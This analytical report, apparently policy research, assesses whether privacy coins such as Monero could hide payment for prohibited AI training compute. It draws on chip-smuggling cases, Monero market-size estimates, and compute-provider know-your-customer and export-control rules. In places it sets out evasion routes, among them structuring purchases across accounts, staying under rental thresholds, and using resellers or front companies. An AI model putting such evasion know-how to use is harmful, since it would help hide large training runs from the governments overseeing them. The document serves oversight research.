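Monero's cryptography doesn't stop exchanges from sharing customers' names under the travel rule, because they send the names in a separate message. If the buyer and the provider both used exchanges that followed the rule, each exchange would have both names, even though the ledger showed neither. But if one side uses a private wallet, there is no second company to receive the message. EU rules can then require the exchange to verify whether its customer owns or controls the outside address, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Even if the exchange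 verifies this correctly, it doesn't learn where the coins go next.

| What monitoring needs | Bank transfer | Direct Monero payment | Monero withdrawn from a regulated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Payer and payee | Neither | The exchange's own customer |
| A company with a duty to look | Usually at both ends | None | The exchange, until the coins leave |
| A message with both names | Yes | None | Only if another regulated company receives the coins |
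| Power to stop the money | Yes | None | Only before the coins leave |

Enforcement of the travel rule is patchy. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83 per cent) had passed a law to implement it, up from 73 per cent in 2025. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued any findings or taken any action over companies' compliance. That is 60 per cent, although FATF's summary describes it as "almost half". Many of the laws are recent, which probably explains some of the delay.

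### Barring exchanges from Monero

The EU will give up most of what a regulated exchange provides for monitoring Monero. Article 79 of the 2024 regulation bans banks, other financial institutions and crypto companies from keeping accounts that allow the "increased obfuscation of transactions, including through anonymity-enhancing coins". The ban starts in July 2027 with the rest of the law.

Owning Monero will remain legal. According to Mondaq, the ban exempts companies that make wallet software or devices, as long as they have no access to the coins. Article 79 doesn't mention ordinary businesses that accept payment into their own wallets. Article 80 stops businesses from taking more than €10,000 in cash but doesn't mention crypto. A European compute provider could probably still accept Monero under these two articles, though it could not sell the coins through a licensed EU exchange.

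Some exchanges dropped Monero years before they had to. *Bitcoin Transactions Are Public and Monero's Are Hidden* (Daodu, 2026) lists the main cases. Binance delisted it worldwide on February 20, 2024, and Kraken ended trading and deposits in the European Economic Area on October 31 of that year. The regulator of Dubai's international financial centre has also banned privacy tokens. According to Daodu, this happened because an exchange's compliance staff can check where bitcoins came from but can't do the same for Monero.

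Binance's decision to delist Monero has a drawback for investigators. The Monero trail in the Vastaamo case reportedly ended at Binance. A similar trail today would have to end somewhere else, possibly at a company that keeps no useful records.

### Fewer purchases or fewer records?

Supporters of bans on privacy coins expect them to make the coins harder to convert into ordinary money. A seller of compute has to pay for electricity and staff in ordinary money, so Monero is less attractive if no large exchange will convert it. Opponents expect the trade to move to places where nobody checks customers or keeps records. They also object that a ban takes privacy away from businesses with legitimate commercial secrets.

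FATF's survey offers some evidence that governments can enforce bans. Among the 21 jurisdictions that prohibit crypto businesses altogether, 16 had acted against illegal operators, compared with 9 of 17 the year before. The same report's summary, however, describes these jurisdictions as having made no progress. Governments have also had exchanges' apps removed from app stores and restricted unlicensed exchanges' access to domestic banks. This evidence concerns crypto businesses in general, and a count of enforcement actions doesn't show how many customers stopped using them.

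The same FATF report contains evidence that trade moves elsewhere. Some offshore exchanges seek customers in countries where they have no licence, and some relax their identity checks to attract them. Others open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary retail customers. The Cambodian group whose $29 million was frozen responded by launching its own stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

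People have also kept using Monero since the delistings. It averaged more than 20,000 transactions a day in April 2026, two years after Binance dropped it, and Daodu reports that its price outperformed the major cryptocurrencies that October. These figures don't show where people now buy and sell it, and prices rise for many reasons.

Both sides could be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people a year would buy forbidden compute with Monero, 60 of them with coins from a regulated exchange. Every regulated exchange then bans Monero, and 40 of the 60 give up while 20 find coins elsewhere. Purchases fall from 100 to 60, and purchases with a record at a regulated exchange fall from 60 to zero. The ban has prevented many purchases but made the remaining ones harder to investigate.

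Nobody seems to have published data on the real proportions, and I can't estimate them usefully. But I expect a buyer prepared to risk prison for tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to be less likely to give up than a casual user, so the ban would mostly deter people whom a compute monitor was not looking for.

### Chip buyers who paid through banks

People who buy chips illegally may not need a privacy coin. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped to fund. Alan Hao Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, as did Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global.

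The Wire China used the court papers to reconstruct how the payments worked. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Hao Global bought the chips from Lenovo, which is not accused in the papers of taking part. For the first order, worth $10.8 million, Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen.

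On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo $1.5 million as the deposit on a $55.6 million order. Lenovo's bank would have seen a Texas company paying a computer supplier. If Hao Global used one bank for both payments, that bank could have noticed money arriving from abroad and leaving in full within two days. This pattern is a common warning sign of money laundering, but it also occurs when an honest dealer passes a customer's deposit on to a supplier.

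Checking Fortune Global's shareholders might not have revealed who controlled it, because on paper one person, Wang Lei, owned the whole company. The Wire China found signs that Shengda, a Shenzhen company, really controlled it, such as a Shengda email address in the registration of Fortune Global's website. EU law generally requires banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company, and to check separately whether anyone controls it by other means.

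Investigators made progress by tracking the goods. Export control agents detained a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, and in May they "received information" about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that somebody had volunteered that information. Nothing public suggests that a bank's report started the case. This is only weak evidence that the banks missed the smuggling, because American law keeps such reports secret.

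A Florida case raises harder questions for the banks. The US Department of Justice charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). Their alleged front company, Janford Realtor, had never taken part in a real estate transaction. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), they used it to order chips for customers they had found in China. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* reports that two Chinese companies sent money to Janford and to an electronics company in Alabama.

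A supposed estate agent that takes money from China and buys AI chips shows a clear mismatch between its stated business and its payments. Even so, the indictment says that 400 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, before law enforcement disrupted two further exports. If the allegations are true, either the banks didn't report the payments or their reports came too late to stop the first two shipments.

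Payment records were more useful as evidence. Prosecutors in Florida brought money laundering charges based on particular wire transfers. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* describes another case, in which a California company shipped goods to firms in Singapore and Malaysia but took payments from firms in Hong Kong and China. Wasil and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison when they suggested checking financial data against customs records. A direct Monero payment would have given investigators no payer or country to compare, although they would still have had the shipping records and any chips they seized.

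These cases can't show how often buyers use privacy coins. They include only people whom investigators caught, and bank records may have helped to catch them. Buyers who paid in Monero might be missing from the court records because Monero kept them from being caught.

The cases show that banks don't reliably prevent such purchases, and the sums involved can be much larger. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports a guilty plea in a case where prosecutors allege a plan to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes an alleged $300 million scheme that used false paperwork to route servers through Malaysia and Singapore. False statements about where goods are going would deceive a bank as easily as they deceive a supplier.

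A buyer might not even have to lie to the seller. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US-based, Chinese-owned companies, some of which bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. As with chips sold to overseas data centres, the original payment would not have shown a bank who would use them.

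### How much bank monitoring catches

The best-known estimate of how well the world's anti-money-laundering system works comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In 2011 it estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol later estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

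Neither figure directly measures what banks notice. Even if a bank correctly reports a payment, the police may never follow it up, or may arrest the owner without recovering the money. Both estimates also depend on a rough guess at the total amount of criminal money, and neither counts crimes that monitoring deterred. Still, they make it hard to argue that a bank transfer for forbidden compute would usually lead to a seizure.

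Recovery figures for cryptocurrency are no easier to compare. Comsure, a compliance firm, cites FATF's finding that investigators had recovered 3.8 per cent of the $1.46 billion that North Korea stole from the exchange Bybit in 2025. That share is higher than either bank estimate, but it comes from one famous theft of a known amount, in which anyone could watch the coins move on public ledgers. There seems to be no published estimate for unauthorised compute purchases, whether buyers pay through banks or in crypto.

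### Which failures belong to the coin

Direct cryptocurrency payments in general, including those in Bitcoin, involve no verified account, no company with a duty to report and no way to freeze the coins. Monero also lacks the traceable public ledger that investigators could otherwise use to make up for these gaps. This makes an exchange's records less useful, because the ledger doesn't connect a customer's withdrawal to the seller who eventually received the coins.

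In the Hao Global case, investigators could get records of the January 2025 wires from a bank, with dates, amounts and company names. If Fortune Global had paid directly in Monero, investigators would have needed a seized wallet, a cooperative witness or an exchange's records to establish the same facts.

Front companies, false statements about the end user, and resale are problems with any form of payment, and so is determining what the buyer did with the compute. If a government could eliminate privacy coins, it would again be able to see the payer's name, but that name might belong to a front company such as Janford Realtor.

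## Could a large training run be paid for in a privacy coin without showing in the market?

The chip smugglers in the American cases moved tens of millions of dollars through banks, where such sums are routine. Monero's market is far smaller. Someone paying for a large training run in Monero would usually have to buy a lot of it first, which could visibly raise the price, depending on the cost of the run and Monero's normal trading volume.

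### The bill for a training run

Doing 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 3,200 chips running for three months.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis publishes an hourly index of GPU rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as an average of prices across the cloud market that gives the biggest cloud companies more weight and rejects implausible jumps. In spring 2026 the index price of an H100 was $2.82 an hour, so 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $19.6 million. The price was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, but it has hardly moved since the summer of 2025.

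Other price measures give similar totals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost between $19 million and $24.5 million. But a buyer might not find thousands of chips at these prices, because SemiAnalysis listed some kinds of H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026.

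Newer chips are cheaper for the same work. SemiAnalysis puts the price of Nvidia's B200 at $3.68 an hour, about 30 per cent more than the H100, but the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, according to Nvidia's specifications. If developers use both chips equally efficiently, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million on B200s.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much, or $196 million on H100s. Runs of that size are no longer rare. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that amount by the start of 2027. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $980 million at the H100 index price.

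Published estimates for the largest runs are lower than the rental figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Much of the gap comes from Epoch AI's method, which *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) explains. The method starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and counts only the part of their working life that the run uses. A buyer without a data centre has to rent, and the rent also covers the provider's building, staff and profit, so the rental figure is the better guide to what that buyer would pay.

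Even the rental figure excludes experiments and staff. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Epoch AI compared spending on the two using the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fitted the theory that a company copying the leaders needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai's did not, so a secret developer might not be able to skip them. Epoch AI's 2024 work on training costs found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model, and presumably few of them would want to be paid in Monero.

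### How much Monero there is to buy

Monero cost about $600 a coin for much of autumn 2026. InsideBitcoins' *Monero (XMR) Price, Chart & Market Cap* lists it at $596.65, for example. Roughly 18.8 million coins exist, so the total supply was worth about $11.3 billion.

That total overstates what a buyer could get, because some owners have lost their keys and many others don't want to sell at today's price. New coins would add little. The network creates only 0.6 of a coin about every two minutes, or about $260,000 worth a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost as much as about 11 weeks of new coins, so the buyer would have to get nearly all of the coins from existing owners.

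Daily trading volume would be a better measure of what the market can absorb, but the true figure is hard to know. Price websites add up the volumes that exchanges report, and an exchange can inflate its volume by trading with itself. Analysts can at least compare Bitcoin's reported trades with the coins that visibly enter and leave an exchange, but outsiders can't do this for Monero because it hides the amounts. The last column of the table below therefore uses an invented figure of $100 million in genuine trades a day. Halving that figure would double the times in the column.

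| Purchase | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.82 an hour | Share of all Monero | Equal to all trading for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s for 30 days | 46,080 | $130,000 | 0.001% | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $19.6 million | 0.17% | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $196 million | 1.7% | 2 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 347 million | $980 million | 8.7% | 10 days |

The biggest chip smuggling case is larger than any entry in this table. The servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme were worth about $2.5 billion, more than a fifth of the value of all the Monero in existence.

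The market has probably become thinner since these prices were recorded. KuCoin, one of the last big exchanges to offer Monero, stopped trading it on November 30 (Iqbal, 2026, *KuCoin delists Monero*).

### The bitcoin theft of April 2025

Two large thefts show what can happen when someone converts a fortune into Monero. The first became public on April 28, 2025, when ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who tracks stolen cryptocurrency, flagged a transfer of 3,520 bitcoins worth $330.7 million. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes ZachXBT as writing that the money was soon swapped for Monero, whose price jumped 50 per cent. *Monero Price Surge Likely Attributable to Large Hack* (2025) gives the rise as nearly 40 per cent.

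Monero traded at about $230 before the jump, so the stolen bitcoins were worth nearly 8 per cent of all the Monero in existence. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost close to the same share today.

The link between the theft and the price is fairly convincing. The sum was very large for this market, the rise came within hours of the transfer, and no other explanation seems to have much support. How much the theft raised the price is less certain. Traders who saw the price rising may have bought as well, and some of the stolen money may never have reached Monero. *Monero Price Surge Likely Attributable to Large Hack* adds that exchanges had already delisted the coin, which left a thinner market and made the price jump further.

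ZachXBT also inferred that the bitcoins had been stolen. They belonged to a long-standing holder who used large American exchanges, they moved very suddenly, and whoever moved them lost millions of dollars to fees. An owner converting their own money would be unlikely to accept those losses. These clues all came from the Bitcoin side of the trade, where the ledger is public. Monero's price showed that somebody was buying heavily, but ZachXBT needed the bitcoin transfer to explain why.

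### The French bank in November 2026

The second theft was smaller and showed much less in the market. At the start of November 2026, attackers got into the systems of Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French banking group, through one of its suppliers and sent money out of the bank's own account. ZachXBT was the first to report the theft publicly and estimated the loss at more than $133 million.

The bank would not confirm that figure but could "validate the order of magnitude" (Martin, 2026, *French bank confirms cyber heist*). Its own early estimate was about €100 million, or $112 million (Stone, 2026, *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa Confirms Cyberattack in Crypto Theft*). ZachXBT traced $108.8 million of the stolen money through public ledgers towards Monero. Nobody has published how much reached Monero, and the bank says some of the converted money has been frozen.

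Daodu (2026), in *Hackers Who Allegedly Took $133 Million From a French Bank*, doubted that the theft had raised Monero's price. Monero had gained about 14 per cent in 30 days while Bitcoin lost 6 per cent and Ethereum 10 per cent, which suggests that people wanted Monero in particular. But on the day the bank's name came out, Monero rose by only 2.6 per cent, less than Bitcoin (4 per cent), Ethereum (6 per cent) or Zcash (10 per cent).

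Neither comparison settles the question. The theft began on November 1, after most of the 30 days had passed, so it can't explain most of that period's buying. The day the name came out is also a poor test, because the thieves had been moving the money for several days by then and may have finished buying. A fair test would need Monero's hourly prices from November 1 and the times of the conversions.

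The $133 million stolen is less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost, and even if all of it had gone into Monero, it would have been a little over 1 per cent of the coin's total value. ZachXBT detected the theft by watching withdrawals from exchange accounts. Journalists then looked for an effect on Monero's price and, in contrast to April 2025, found no clear one, although they knew roughly when to look.

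### Does scale expose the buyer?

The largest training runs probably could not be paid for secretly in Monero, because the purchase would be too big for the market. A buyer who needed $980 million in Monero would have to acquire almost 9 per cent of all existing coins, and in April 2025 the purchase of a smaller share coincided with a price jump of 40 to 50 per cent. The compute seller would probably then have to sell the coins, which could push the price back down and give observers a second chance to notice something odd.

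The argument is much weaker at 10²⁵ FLOP. What happened in April 2025 gives a crude estimate of the effect. If price rises are proportional to the share of all coins bought, a $19.6 million purchase in similar circumstances would raise the price by about 1 per cent. Studies of other markets often find that the effect grows more like the square root of the purchase size, in which case the rise would be about 7 or 8 per cent. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same two methods give 11 and 24 per cent.

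These estimates rest on one event in a thinner market, and the French case suggests they may be too high. They imply that a $133 million purchase would raise the price by 7 to 19 per cent. Monero gained only 14 per cent in the whole month, which is hard to reconcile with a 19 per cent jump but could include one of 7 per cent. Alternatively, the thieves may have spent only part of what they stole on Monero.

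A rise of a few per cent would not stand out in any case. Monero set a record of $798 in January 2026, fell to about $300 in the following months and was back above $600 by November. *Monero's Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) reports that the price fell by 15 per cent when KuCoin announced on November 26 that it would drop the coin. All these swings can be explained without a secret buyer of compute. Delistings also make the market thinner, so a large purchase moves the price further, but so does everything else that affects it.

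Small rentals leave no signal in the market. Renting 64 chips for a month costs about as much as people trade in two minutes at the hypothetical volume. This matters for export controls, which can forbid a sale of any size to a particular customer.

A fixed training limit also becomes easier to evade as computing gets cheaper. The move from H100s to B200s alone nearly halves the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless Monero's market shrinks just as fast, the payment for a prohibited run of the same size will be a smaller share of that market each year.

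Thefts are also easier to notice than purchases. A bank will notice that it has lost €100 million, and ZachXBT looks specifically for stolen money. When someone buys Monero with their own money, there is no victim to complain. If they pay in bitcoin, the open ledger shows a large transfer, but it may look like an ordinary investor's currency exchange. As with the police cases, the public record leaves out any large conversion that nobody noticed.

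A government could not tell from even a dramatic rise in a privacy coin's price whether the buyer was a thief, an investor or a developer paying for a training run. In April 2025, the public learned that somebody had bought a great deal of Monero, and ZachXBT identified the bitcoins that probably paid for it, but neither the price nor the transfer showed who the thief was.

The jump would still give investigators a date and a rough minimum size for the purchase. They could ask regulated exchanges who had bought heavily that day, and ask compute providers whether anyone had ordered tens of thousands of chips soon afterwards. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for three months. Few companies could supply that many, and those that could would probably remember the customer.

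## What can the seller of compute see that the ledger hides?

At autumn 2026 prices, the 72 coins in the earlier example were worth about $43,000, enough to rent 64 H100s for ten days. If the buyer spent them this way, a monitor watching the Monero ledger would see the same uninformative transaction as before, but the provider would see a customer open an account, order 64 chips, pay an invoice and use the machines.

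| | Monitor with only the ledger | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Two rings of 16 possible outputs | An account, with whatever name and contact details the customer gave |
| Amount | Hidden | 72 coins, matched to an invoice |
| Purchase | No sign that it was compute | 64 H100s for ten days, or 15,360 chip-hours |
| Use | Nothing | How the chips were connected, how busy they were and how much data went in and out |

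A provider that accepts Monero can link each payment to an account, because it has to know which customer has paid. But it can't tell where the coins came from, including whether they came from an exchange, because it sees the same 16 candidates for each spent output as everyone else.

The provider also knows roughly how much computing the customer did. At the rate used earlier, 15,360 chip-hours come to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, or one 450th of the AI Act's threshold. The customer can't have done much more than that on the rented chips, because an H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which limits the whole rental to about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic would double that limit.

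The first entry in the provider's column, the customer's identity, is the weak one, because a provider that asks only for an email address may not know who the customer is, even if it knows everything else about the rental.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify their customers. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

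The scheme would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold in total FLOP, initially set around the compute used to train models such as GPT-4. That threshold would have covered a handful of models in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out each customer's running total from records they already keep.

A customer might buy compute gradually, so providers would have to track the running total and start the identity check before it reached the threshold. For example, a customer who rents 3,200 H100s adds about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after three months. A provider that started checking at the halfway point would have about 45 days to finish.

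The check would resemble a bank's check on a corporate client. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identities of anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or otherwise controls it. It would compare these details with government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would keep records, and report customers to the government only if they matched a high-risk profile.

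Egan and Heim list possible warning signs for such a profile. Some concern the customer's identity, such as being on a US sanctions list or having strong ties to a country of concern. Others concern the rental, such as large data flows to or from such a country and requests for far more compute than leading models need.

A provider could treat an unclear source of funding as a warning sign and require the customer to explain it or lose access. A customer who pays in Monero would have trouble explaining it convincingly from the ledger alone. They could show an exchange's record of the withdrawal, but that would reveal much of what Monero conceals. Under this kind of rule, paying in Monero would draw attention to a large customer.

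Experience with banks suggests that the duty would need to be enforced with penalties. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

A provider can cut off a rental at any moment, whereas a chip seller can't take chips back once they have left the country. A large training run lasts for months, so even a provider that discovered it late could stop it before it finished.

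### Telling training from other work

A provider that knows a customer's name can enforce a rule about who may rent chips, but to enforce a limit on training it must also know what the customer does with them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can identify the type of a workload, such as large-scale training, and how much compute it used without reading the customer's code or data. They say providers can do this with non-confidential information that they largely have already.

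Training an AI model uses chips differently from running a finished one. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work on one model day and night for weeks, constantly exchanging results, so they need very fast connections. A company answering users' questions with a finished model can spread the work over many small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other, and its traffic rises and falls with its users' daily activity. Compute buyers usually specify the number of chips and the connections between them in the order, so the provider knows both before the work begins.

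Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably develop ways to recognise relevant workloads, but they give no error rate and list resistance to deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. Training has become harder to recognise since 2024. Developers now do much of it by having a model produce many answers and then adjusting the model according to how good those answers were. While the model is producing answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers.

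Even so, the provider is in a far better position than someone trying to classify Monero transactions. It has to consider a few very large customers rather than 20,000 or more payments a day, and it can ask them about anything that looks odd. It can also rule out most customers on size alone, since 64 chips rented for ten days, for example, can't train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the traffic looks like.

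Some rules would require information that the provider can't see. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to make it impossible for them to look at a customer's data. They may still be able to see the type and size of the job.

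### The law in late 2026

The United States does not seem to impose a general duty of the kind Egan and Heim proposed. The nearest attempt began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As Heim and colleagues explain, the order called for compute providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the identity checks also had a legal basis in a 2021 order.

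Export controls have moved further. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the old gap for rented compute to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014.

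The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres narrows this exemption considerably. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Only data centres that already served the customers in question have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Some press accounts mistook this period for a general delay.

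The rule covers data centres that provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

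A threshold equivalent to 760 H100s is fairly low for a limit aimed at training. At the usual rate, that many would take more than a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP, and a customer who wanted to finish in three months would need four times as many. But 64 H100s are only a twelfth of the threshold, and because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a small rental stays below the threshold however long it lasts.

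Summaries of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to a single company or to all the covered companies a data centre serves, combined. The rule does add together "linked" data centres that share work as a unit, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how it does this.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on indirect ownership. This duty is the most useful part of the text for a payment monitor. If a data centre begins serving covered customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may also need a licence.

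The licence requirement depends on what the company knows, but a company can't escape it by refusing to ask questions. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and investigators can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. An overseas data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to an anonymous account for Monero would struggle to show that it had done due diligence.

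The buyer's ultimate parent company matters for chip sales too. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance from May 31, 2026, confirming that existing licence requirements cover foreign subsidiaries of companies based in the restricted countries. A seller that checks only the delivery address or the country of the buyer's bank can therefore miss a parent company whose location makes the sale illegal.

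The November rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because it applies to chips that are exported or that change hands abroad.

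Congress has considered closing that gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled chips, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but was still before Congress in July. The bipartisan Cloud Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Careful companies might send useful reports under this voluntary scheme, but a company that preferred not to know its customers could ignore it.

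Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The annual defence bill could carry similar measures. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a House version with a Senate committee's version. Supporters of tighter controls can expect votes from both parties, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

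Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that China, the European Union and the UK were also trying to impose reporting duties on AI companies or compute providers. The EU's AI Act puts the duty to notify on the model's developer, so a cloud company that rents chips to that developer does not have to work out whether a training run has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Customers the checks would miss

Almost none of this would detect the buyer in the example. The rental's 2.2 × 10²² FLOP is far below the level of GPT-4, and its 64 chips are well under the November threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models, including some that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch them would produce too much information to be useful.

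A large customer could try to look like several small ones. Bank customers did this when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, a practice called structuring that later became a crime. Egan and Heim expect the same problem with compute. They would make each provider responsible for spotting a single customer behind several accounts and have providers share information with each other.

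Privacy coins make it harder to find linked accounts. Companies that look for them often compare payment details, because two accounts that use the same bank card probably belong to the same person. Two Monero payments from one wallet normally share nothing that a provider could compare, so the provider would have to rely on other evidence, such as sign-in records, the timing of orders and the connections between the rented machines.

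The connections between chips may be the most dependable evidence. A training run works best when its chips can exchange results quickly, so splitting one among unrelated accounts at several companies makes it slower and more expensive. But developers are getting better at training across distant sites, and providers may see the traffic between those sites only if they pool their records.

A reseller might rent thousands of chips from a provider and then rent them out in small lots. The provider sees one large, named customer with a plausible business, while only the reseller knows who uses the machines. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate such subletting where relevant, and the November rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Both approaches depend on the reseller keeping honest records, because a provider can't easily verify who another company's customers are.

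False identities can defeat the check even when everyone follows the rules. Arnold found that generative AI can produce convincing identity documents, but a real company may be a better disguise than a forged licence. Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in the Florida case, was a real legal entity and would have appeared in a registry, though a provider might have noticed that an estate agent had no obvious need for AI chips. Hao Global would have been harder to catch, because a Houston technology company ordering servers looks ordinary unless someone asks where the servers are going.

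No single government can regulate every provider. A purely American identity rule would bind American companies, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. The November rule reaches further because it applies to American technology wherever it goes. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers even controlled parts built into a foreign-made product, and holders who had no part in the original sale. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. These measures don't help with a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, or with one whose owner is already breaking American law and sees little extra risk in doing so again.

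A developer that owns its chips has no compute provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies might keep equivalent records on their own use, and Heim and colleagues want to prevent a company from avoiding the rules by calling its compute internal. Such records could work for well-known companies that inspectors can visit. Someone who had bought smuggled chips would not keep such records, so the chip seller would be the last outsider who could notice.

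### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers object to checks mainly because they trust the provider with valuable secrets. Egan and Heim expect a strong reaction from industry if checks intrude on customers' data, and cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example of how badly such conflicts can go. They reply that a provider needs only the chip-hours and the layout of the machines, which it already knows.

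That reply is convincing about the size of a training run but less so about the rest of the scheme. A provider that watches for large data flows to particular countries is doing more than reading its own invoices. It would also hold the dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners and senior staff, which could be stolen. People with lawful reasons for paying privately would lose most of that privacy once they became large customers. The threshold limits the harm because it spares nearly everyone who rents a few chips for research or a small business.

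The other common objection is cost, which has been high in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that in 2022 financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, complying with rules against financial crime. They argue that policing compute would cost much less because the scheme would affect few customers, and the providers able to serve them are mostly rich companies.

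The size of the bills is a reason to reserve thorough investigations for large customers. Suppose, as an invented figure, that investigating a customer thoroughly costs $50,000. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $19.6 million needed to rent H100s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but more than the entire $43,000 rental in the example. A quick identity check costs far less, so a government could still require one for small customers, but it could not afford to have every one of them investigated.

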